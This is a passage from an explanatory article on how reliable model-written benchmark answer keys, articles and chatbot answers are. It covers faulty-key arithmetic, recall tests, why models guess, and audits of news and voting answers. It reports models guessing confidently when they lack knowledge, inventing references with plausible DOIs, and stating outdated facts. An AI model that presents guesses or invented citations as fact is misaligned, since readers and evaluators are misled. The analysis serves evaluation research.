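# How reliable are facts, questions and answers written by language models, and does agreement between models verify them?

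## What an answer key does in an evaluation, and what happens when it is wrong

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and can then produce text, including answers to questions. Developers, buyers and government testers compare models by asking each one the same questions and counting the right answers. A fixed set of such questions is called a benchmark. The count depends on the answer key, which is the set of answers that the evaluation treats as correct. Each answer in the key is called a reference answer.

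People who know a subject can write an evaluation's questions and answer key by hand, but developers increasingly use language models for both, as *Ask-E* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. The same models also write explanatory articles. Accuracy matters to an article's readers, but it matters more in an evaluation, because a mistake in the key changes the score of every model that takes the test.

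### From question to score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. The evaluation is closed-book, meaning the model has no documents or search tool and must answer from what it learned in training. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, and that no answer is better than a wrong one.

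A second model then compares the answer with the reference answer and assigns one of four grades. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, since it is accurate but less detailed than the question requires. "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is incorrect. A reply that the model cannot be certain without consulting a table is an abstention, meaning that the model declined to answer, and is graded as not attempted.

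The grades from one answer key can be combined into several scores. Suppose a model takes 100 questions and gets 40 right, 30 wrong and 10 partly right, and abstains on 20. Its accuracy is 40%. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave a wrong answer on 30 of the 60 questions it did not get right. Jackson and colleagues also subtract wrong answers from right ones, which gives this model 10 on a scale from −100 to 100.

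The second model in this procedure is a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answer. Because graders also make mistakes, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, advises testers to compare a grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. Jackson and colleagues did this with four models and chose the one that came closest to manual grading. This check shows how well a grader compares answers with the key, but not whether the key is correct. If the key's 24.8 were a slip for 28.4, a flawless grader would mark every correct answer wrong. A wrong key has the same effect in multiple-choice tests, where a simple program matches letters instead of a model grader scoring the answers.

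A key error is an entry in the answer key that is wrong or whose question has no single right answer. For example, an early draft question for AA-Omniscience asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, but many cases did. The revised version asks for the 2020 Privy Council case.

### Why models write the questions

Automated benchmarks are popular partly because they suit testers who are short of time, expertise or money, as the US standards agency NIST points out in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. People who write benchmarks face the same shortages. Oncologists can charge up to $500 an hour for labelling, according to *Metric Match* (2026). In nuclear engineering, an earlier expert-written set had just 100 questions, and *NuclearQAv2* (2026) describes such sets as high in quality but small and expensive.

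Models write questions far more cheaply than people do. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, report half a cent and about 23 seconds per question. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, produced 1,854 multiple-choice questions from five textbooks for $515, or 28 cents each. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, put the cost of their model-written queries on occupational tasks below $1,000. They estimate that the queries for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark from working professionals, cost more than $500,000, but concede that GDPval has the better data.

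*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons besides price for having models write test questions. Models master new benchmarks quickly, so testers need new ones. Companies want tests that fit their own tasks. And in some fields, models have caught up with the people who would otherwise write the questions.

Checking problems still takes a lot of expert time. Islam and colleagues engaged two experts, a PhD graduate in machine learning and a PhD student in finance, who needed about 24 minutes per problem. At that pace the whole set would take about 740 hours, so the experts inspected samples.

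### Ways to check a model-written answer

A checker can compare the key's answer with a source. This is easiest when the question is source-grounded, meaning that it comes from a named document that contains the answer. In the question set of *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), each question is based on one biomedical paper, and the key lists two to four claims from that paper that a good answer must state. Comparing the key with the paper can show that they agree, but not that the paper is right or that no other paper contradicts it.

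A qualified person can also check the answer. Three biomedical experts reviewed 180 Redpine questions that had passed the automated checks. They left 125 unchanged, reworded 40, edited the key for 14 and dropped one. These reviewers saw the key and its evidence beside each question. The medical and legal benchmarks in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model report, use a stricter process. A second expert answers without seeing the author's answer, and a third reviews any disagreement. This third step is called adjudication, which means that a qualified person consults sources and decides a disputed item. Because expert time is scarce, some projects use experts only for the final review. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) does this, and automates fact extraction, drafting and the first quality control.

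The cheapest way to check an answer is to ask models. A tester can put the same question to one model ten times. If eight of the replies give the same answer, the model's self-consistency on that question is 80%. The tester can also ask different models and see whether they give the same answer, which is called cross-model agreement. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) reports using four models to score the political history of twelve countries for about $15, and treats agreement across independent models as a measurable proxy for reliability.

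Models that agree may not be independent. Models from one developer, or built on one base model, form a model family and share much of their training. Even models from rival developers may have learned the same error from the same web pages. The evidence an agreeing model adds depends on error correlation, the extent to which two models get the same questions wrong more often than their error rates predict.

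Islam and colleagues used all of these checks. They drew the questions from textbooks, had a model from a second developer verify them, and sent samples to experts. They still conclude that expert validation is necessary.

### The arithmetic of a faulty key

Suppose 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, a rate within the range that audits of well-known benchmarks have found. A model that answers every question correctly will fail to match the key on those items and score 94%.

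Suppose model A answers 95% of the sound items correctly and never matches a wrong entry in the key. Model B answers only 93% of the sound items correctly, but it gives the key's wrong answer on half of the faulty items.

| | Right on sound items (94% of the test) | Matches the key on faulty items (6%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 0% | 94.0% |
| Model A | 95% | 0% | 89.3% |
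| Model B | 93% | 50% | 90.4% |

Model B comes out ahead. In general, if *e* is the share of faulty entries, *a* a model's accuracy on sound items and *m* the rate at which it matches wrong entries, then

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*.

The order reverses because the two models match the wrong entries at different rates (*m*). If *m* were the same for both, the last term would be too, and Model A's lead would only shrink from 2 points to 1.88. With the figures above, Model B overtakes Model A once the share of faulty entries passes 3.8%.

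The true gap is wider than the table suggests. If every faulty item has a right answer and Model A answers 95% of those items correctly, as it does the rest, then it is right on 95% of the whole test. Model B is wrong wherever it repeats the key's mistake, so its true accuracy is at most 90.4%. Model A is therefore at least 4.6 points more accurate, yet it scores 1.1 points lower under the faulty key.

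So errors in an answer key add noise to the scores, and they also inflate the scores of models that make the same mistakes as the key's author. When a language model wrote the key, that model and models related to it are the most likely to make those mistakes.

### Evidence that models share the key's mistakes

Yuan and colleagues measured this effect in *Silencer*. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, then took all the tests. The researchers expressed each model's score relative to the average of a reference group, and compared it with the model's relative score on a benchmark with human-written answers. The models did better on their own tests, by 10.3% of the reference group's average in mathematics and 5.8% in language understanding.

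To isolate the role of the key, the researchers kept the human-written questions and replaced only the human answers with the model's own. The advantage was still 0.092 and 0.055. They also estimated the effects of familiar wording and of a favourable choice of subjects. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language.

These models are old by now, and the size of the effect may well have changed. The mechanism has not, as a short proof in the same paper makes clear. Let *p*ᵢ(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question. The chance that the model matches a key entry it wrote itself on a separate attempt is the sum of *p*ᵢ(*y*)² over all answers. Average this over *T* models, subtract the average match over all pairings of key-writer and test-taker, and the difference is

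(1 / 2*T*²) × Σ [*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*)]²,

with the sum running over all pairs of models and all answers. A sum of squares cannot be negative. For instance, if one model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, each matches itself 68% of the time and the other 32%. Nothing in the calculation depends on which answer is true.

A model can share an answer key's mistakes even if it didn't write the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and used the pattern of answers to flag key entries that were probably wrong. One of the models was Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. On preference tasks, it agreed with 78% of the flagged entries, compared with 38% for other reward models. If 5% of a test's entries are wrong,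 a difference of that size adds two points to the model's score. Land and Bikel suspect that the model's training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to them, but they cannot tell which from the answers alone. They write that such errors last because benchmark developers rarely revisit a key after release and later benchmarks copy its mistakes.

### How far scores and rankings move

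An early study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), showed how wrong labels could distort the ranking of models. Larger image-recognition networks reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, but correcting the labels did not change the rankings. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, the smaller of two networks would have overtaken the larger on corrected labels only if the prevalence of mislabelled images had risen by 6%.

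Newer results on image benchmarks are similar. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, after one correction of the labels, 26% of the best of 103 models' former errors were marked right, and 13% of its former successes were marked wrong because they named things absent from the picture. These changes nearly cancelled, and the model's score rose by one point. On one set of difficult images, roughly one pair of models in twenty changed order after correction (Kendall's τ = 0.90).

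The shifts can be larger among language models, especially when scores are close together near the top. If 6% of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that answers 99% of the sound items correctly and never matches a wrong entry loses 6.9 points, 6 of them because of the key. The ranking of such models therefore depends mostly on how they answer the items with wrong keys, rather than on their own mistakes. For example, about 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is invalid. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original set and second from the top after revision.

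Even fewer errors can change the ranking when two systems have close scores. Correcting one entry in a test of *N* questions can change the gap between them by as much as 2/*N*, because one system may gain a correct answer while the other loses one. *SALUS* (2026) applies this to BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, whose development set has 1,534 items. Eight such corrections, all favoring the trailing system, would be enough to erase a lead of one percentage point.

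*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions from many disciplines. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer had been wrong. These gains may overstate the effect of the errors, because models helped the experts find and repair them, and the repairs may lean towards answers that models give. Zhai and colleagues warn that flaws may cluster in particular subjects or styles of reasoning, and so favour some model families over others even if nobody has copied anything.

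How much a model-written answer key distorts a score therefore depends on how often models write correct answers, how much more likely an answer is to be correct when other models agree with it, and which checks find the remaining errors.

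## Tests of factual recall: how often models are right from memory

A model that writes an answer key without documents or a search tool relies on what it learned in training. Closed-book tests measure how often models answer correctly under these conditions. On AA-Omniscience, one of the larger current tests, the best model answers 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, and leaves the rest unanswered or partly answered. In November 2025, no model answered more than 39% correctly on the test's first version. Testers chose the questions for their difficulty, so these results don't measure how often models are wrong in everyday use.

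### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI set the pattern for these tests in October 2024 with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions on subjects from science to video games. One asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the company hired people to write the questions using the web. A second person answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two answers agreed. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time, and most had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. A model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, answered less than 40% of the questions correctly.

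Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later reduced the collection to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They report that 119 of the original questions asked for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They dropped near-duplicates like these, balanced the topics and cleaned the answer key. The cleaning made the test easier, so they discarded 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly. That step alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6.

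That score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. The first share, plain accuracy, is easier to interpret. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports an accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

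AA-Omniscience began in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which a model had drafted from published sources. Its three scores, introduced earlier, have simple formulas. If a model gives *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers and abstains *a* times, then

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

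net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, has the newest results and puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Accuracy minus net score gives the share of questions answered wrongly, which is 12%. The hallucination rate is this share divided by the 21% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, or about 57%. Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

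The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right, so a rate of 57% does not mean that 57% of the model's answers are wrong. Of the questions that Claude Fable 5.2 answered outright, it got about 13% wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 4%, but it answers fewer questions correctly than some other models. Claude Fable 5.2, run at different levels of effort, has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can therefore be no more than 64, and because it gives so few wrong answers, its accuracy is at most about 66%. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested at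 launch.

The launch results show how many wrong answers pulled the scores down. The table uses published figures for the accuracies, the hallucination rates of the first, second and fourth models, and Claude 4.1 Opus's net score. The other figures are calculated with the formulas.

| Model (AA-Omniscience v1, November 2025) | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
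| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, and only two other models scored above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku got less than half as many questions right as GPT-5 but had a higher net score, because it also gave less than half as many wrong answers.

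The scores of 4.8 and 67 come from different versions of the test, so although the improvement over the year is real, the gap between them does not measure its size. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy to separate the models, then added new ones and fixed some that were ambiguous or wrong. It also changed the model that grades the answers. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so Claude Fable 5.2 would probably have scored above 67 on the old questions.

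### Knowing an answer and offering one

A model's accuracy depends on how readily it answers as well as on what it knows. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that GPT-5 got 50.9% of the questions right and Claude Opus 4 got 19.2%. But GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions, while Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%. On the questions they attempted, the two were almost equally accurate, at 53.8% and 54.1%. These scores don't show whether Claude Opus 4 declined questions it would have got wrong or withheld many right answers.

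Jackson and colleagues found that, among models whose size is public, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

When Epoch AI, a research group that runs SimpleQA Verified itself, compared models by accuracy alone, their scores were limited by how often they declined to answer. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, so it could not score above 18%, whatever it knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch tested the question alone and with each of nine instructions on 12 models. In August 2026 it began adding one that opens "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for the model's single best guess. Across the models Epoch tested again, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch then retired the old scores.

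A few words from the tester can thus remove nearly all abstention. AA-Omniscience instead tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Accuracies from the two tests are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. Epoch's instruction is better for measuring how much a model has learned, while AA-Omniscience is more informative for someone who plans to have a model fill in an answer key and allow it to leave gaps.

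### How much a search tool adds

The FACTS suite, which Google DeepMind launched with the data-science platform Kaggle in December 2025, tests models with and without search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its four parts. The closed-book part has 2,104 questions that reflect what users ask about, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, so the models' training data very probably included the facts. Another part has 1,884 questions and gives every model the same web search tool.

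| Model | Accuracy, closed-book part | Accuracy, search part |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two parts use different questions, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure the gain from search. The search questions often require several facts in sequence, and Cheng and colleagues excluded any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. They give accuracy with and without search for only one group of questions. These questions link two facts, for instance by asking for the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse instead of John Lennon's. The Gemini models available when the researchers wrote the questions got 30% right without search and 38% with it.

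Eight points is a small gain, and newer models may well do better. But Haas and colleagues found that models with tools scored close to 100% on SimpleQA Verified. The questions probably explain the difference. It is clear what to look up for a SimpleQA question, and one page often contains the answer. In a linked question, the model must first work out whom or what the question is about, and a mistake there leads it to the wrong page.

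Models can add unsupported claims even when they are given the right document. In another part of FACTS, models write long responses based on a supplied text, and a response fails if any claim lacks support or if it does not properly address the request. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 74.2% of the time. This figure is less certain than the others because the two models that graded the responses matched human ratings on only 76% and 72% of 320 trial responses.

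### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute wrong answers to both stages of a model's development. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, developers refine its behaviour, partly to make it more truthful.

Their argument about pretraining holds even if the collection contains no errors. Take all plausible statements of one kind, such as claims about people's birthdays, and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Now imagine a sorting task in which half the statements come from the training text, half are random errors, and the job is to tell which are valid. A language model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability. Count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where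 |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The error rate is the share of the statements the model produces that are false, and the sorting error is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the source of the training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. The middle term is also small when errors far outnumber valid statements, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones, at a rate of at least roughly twice its sorting error.

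"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates that, for facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This draws on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much remains unseen in a sample. If many facts turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong. It should seldom be wrong about capital cities, which appear many times.

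Post-training could in principle solve the problem by teaching the model to say that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues think the way tests are scored discourages this. When a test gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth may give partial credit. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses.

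Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected gain from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. AA-Omniscience's net score charges one point, which puts the threshold at 50%, though its instruction does not tell the model so. Epoch's guessing instruction fits the same scheme with *t* at zero.

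A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature*), adds an experiment with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered SimpleQA questions twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. This precaution reduced errors but also accuracy, so an ordinary leaderboard would have given the models lower scores for using it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the precaution improved every model's score at penalties of one, three and nine points for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the models chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, which also helped. Without the precaution, all four models had negative scores at penalties of three and nine, so they would have scored higher by declining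 every question, even though the penalty was stated in the question.

### Objections to the guessing account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the account altogether. They argue that a language model continues patterns in text and cannot detect that a fact is missing. On their view, it must always produce something, and a learned "I don't know" is one more pattern, so rewards can change how often the phrase appears but cannot make it depend on whether the model knows the answer. They cite their own earlier experiments, in which an outside program checked each claim against a structured store of facts, blocked any that failed, and let no false answers through.

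Those experiments show that an outside check works for the facts it covers, but a model's own confidence also gives some signal of whether its answer is right. When OpenAI asked models to state their confidence in their SimpleQA answers, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, although the models were consistently overconfident. In the *Nature* experiment, models also abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. The negative scores show that this signal is weak.

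*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two explanations besides this one. The first is a mathematical result from 2024, which shows that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system would never state a falsehood if it looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use, so their reply addresses the literal claim better than the concern behind it. The second explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training can reward false statements independently of exams.

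The evidence for the account is also indirect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but do not separate their effects by experiment. The *Nature* study shows which scoring rules favour a cautious model, but not that developers respond to those rules. Epoch's figures suggest that even if scoring pushes every developer towards guessing, developers have some freedom in how far they go. Anthropic and Google both publish scores on accuracy benchmarks, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.

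### What a score on hard questions means

Each of these tests contains questions that earlier models got wrong. OpenAI wanted most SimpleQA questions to stump at least one of its own models. Cheng and colleagues kept a closed-book question only if five open-weight models (models anyone can download) had all failed it. Filters like these keep a test useful as models improve, but they make its error rates a poor guide to how often models get ordinary questions wrong.

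Suppose people ask 10,000 everyday questions, and older models get 500 of them wrong. A new model answers 400 of those 500 correctly, along with all of the other 9,500. Its error rate would be 20% on a test made only from the 500 hard questions, but 1% on all the questions people ask.

The choice of filter models can also favour some models over others. GPT-4o helped to select the questions for SimpleQA Verified, and its F1 score there was 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are from the same family as another filter model, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in the closed-book part of FACTS by filtering with models that they did not rank, but they filtered the search part with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is on their leaderboard. Published questions can also end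 up in training data. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on questions from SimpleQA Verified.

Everyday use can also be harder than a test. People ask vague questions, or questions that rest on a false assumption, and they want whole articles as well as single dates. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether a model that gives better short answers also writes more accurate long texts.

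The scores are a closer guide to the accuracy of model-written answer keys, since people who write tests usually want hard questions too. If Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the key to AA-Omniscience from memory, and the testers dropped every question that it declined or answered only in part, about 13% of the remaining entries would be wrong. In the earlier example of a faulty key, the weaker model overtook the stronger one when 3.8% of the entries were wrong.

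## Audits of generated articles and of chatbots in use

Recall tests grade single short answers, but a model-written article may make a hundred claims, and someone who asks a chatbot how to vote needs the deadline, the exceptions and a link to the right office. To measure accuracy in these settings, researchers check existing model output against sources. In three large audits from 2025 and 2026, between 12% and 20% of chatbots' answers on news or voting were seriously inaccurate or outdated. Many others left out something important or cited a page that did not support them.

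### Checking an article claim by claim

A checker first splits the text into single claims, each of which can be true or false. For example, the sentence "Canberra, an inland city, replaced Melbourne as the seat of Australia's parliament in 1927" contains three: that Canberra lies inland, that it replaced Melbourne as the seat of parliament, and that this happened in 1927. The checker rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, searches for evidence, and labels the claim supported or unsupported. The score is the share of claims that are supported, so an article with 47 supported claims out of 50 scores 94%. This score only approximates accuracy, because the search can miss a page that confirms a true claim, and the source behind a supported claim may be wrong.

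Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced this score in *FActScore* (2023). They had models write short biographies and checked each claim against Wikipedia, which supported only 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. Wei, Yang and colleagues automated the procedure in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). In their system, SAFE, a language model splits the text into claims, writes Google queries for each one and judges the results. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 of them, so the human labels were not a reliable standard either.

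The supported share rewards brevity, since a one-sentence article with one true claim scores 100%. Wei and colleagues therefore combined it with a measure of how much the text covers. If a response has *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims, and a reader wants about *K* facts, then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall = the smaller of *S*/*K* and 1

and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two. With *K* at 64, a response with 30 supported claims and no unsupported ones scores 0.64. One with 60 supported and 6 unsupported claims scores 0.92, although it contains more errors. That ranking may suit a reader who wants a full explanation, but not someone who plans to turn each claim into a reference answer.

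Models have improved a great deal on these tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's reasoning version made about one-sixth as many factual errors as its predecessor, o3, on prompts from the two studies. It also reported that on typical ChatGPT prompts, with web search on, the reasoning version's responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error.

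### How small error rates add up

Even when the accuracy per claim is high, most articles can contain an error. If each claim is right with probability *q*, and the claims are independent, an article with *n* claims contains no error with probability *q*ⁿ. At 98% accuracy, an article of 100 claims contains two errors on average and has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of containing none.

| Accuracy per claim | Chance that an article of 100 claims has no error |
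|---|---|
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Real errors tend to cluster. For example, a wrong birth date also makes the age at death wrong. Suppose the 100 claims form 50 pairs whose two claims are always right or wrong together. The average number of errors is still two, but the chance of an error-free article rises to 36%. The number of entirely correct articles therefore cannot be calculated from the supported share alone. A test-writer who drew one question from each claim would start with about two wrong entries per hundred, whether or not the errors cluster.

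### A model-written encyclopedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok. It is probably the largest published collection of model-written articles. *What Did Elon Change?* (2025) compares a nearly complete copy of the site with Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles were much longer, but much of their content derived from Wikipedia, even in articles with no notice of Wikipedia's licence. The two sites differed more in their sources. Grokipedia cited many more websites that Wikipedia's editors class as generally unreliable or have blacklisted, with dozens of citations to sites like Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Articles on elected officials and controversial topics resembled their Wikipedia versions less than other articles did.

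*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025) compares 1,800 matched pairs of articles by vocabulary, readability, structure, references and meaning. It finds that the paired articles are close in meaning, but Grokipedia's are longer and have fewer references per word.

Neither study checked individual claims, so neither measures how often Grokipedia is right. A poor source can support a true statement. Passages adapted from Wikipedia keep any errors Wikipedia had, so comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia is a weak check. An audit of individual claims would be most informative on the passages that Grok added or changed.

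### References that do not exist

References can be wrong even when the text around them is right. In 2025, Linardon and colleagues at Deakin University had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders, and looked up all 176 references. According to *Study*, a report for the technology site Tech.co (Mallett, 2025), the model had invented 35 of them, or 20%. Of the 141 real ones, 64 had errors such as a wrong date or page number, which left 77 correct.

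The share of fabricated references varied by topic. For depression, which has a vast literature, 4 of 68 references were fabricated, compared with 17 of 60 for binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 for body dysmorphic disorder. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models make more errors on facts that seldom appear in their training text.

Most of the invented references included a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to a paper. Mallett reports that 64% of these DOIs led to a real paper on an unrelated subject, so a program that only tests whether a link works would have accepted them. These rates are for GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, and may not hold for current models. Checking a citation still requires opening the source, because a chatbot with web search can cite a real page that does not contain the claim.

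### What journalists found in news answers

Faulty sourcing was the most common significant issue in the largest audit of chatbots' news answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the audit with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They counted an issue as significant if it had a material effect, for instance if an inaccuracy could mislead the reader.

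By that standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Significant sourcing issues affected 31% of answers, accuracy issues 20% and missing context 14%. Some answers had more than one kind of issue, and many of the 45% had no significant issue with accuracy. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, twice as many as any other assistant, but nearly all of the difference came from its sourcing. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, from 18% to 22%.

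Out-of-date information was one of the most common errors. In late May 2025, weeks after the election of Leo XIV, three assistants named Francis as the current Pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. When asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Recall tests do not measure this kind of error because their questions must have answers that do not change.

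Answers to harder questions also had more problems. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over time. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237), a drop that is unlikely to be chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The later round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, because 22 organisations had to agree on the questions in advance, and assistants do worst on such stories.

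Two features of the design may have affected the ratings. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which ordinary users rarely add. The broadcasters were also judging how rival products treated their work, though they had a second team check every significant issue for evidence.

### Incomplete and outdated answers about voting

Election rules are a good test of completeness, because official sources settle most questions and a missing detail can cause someone to lose their vote. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked each model 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, with web search on. Before grading, they wrote full answers from official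 websites, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes to the law. A language model flagged possible faults, and seven analysts then graded the answers by hand.

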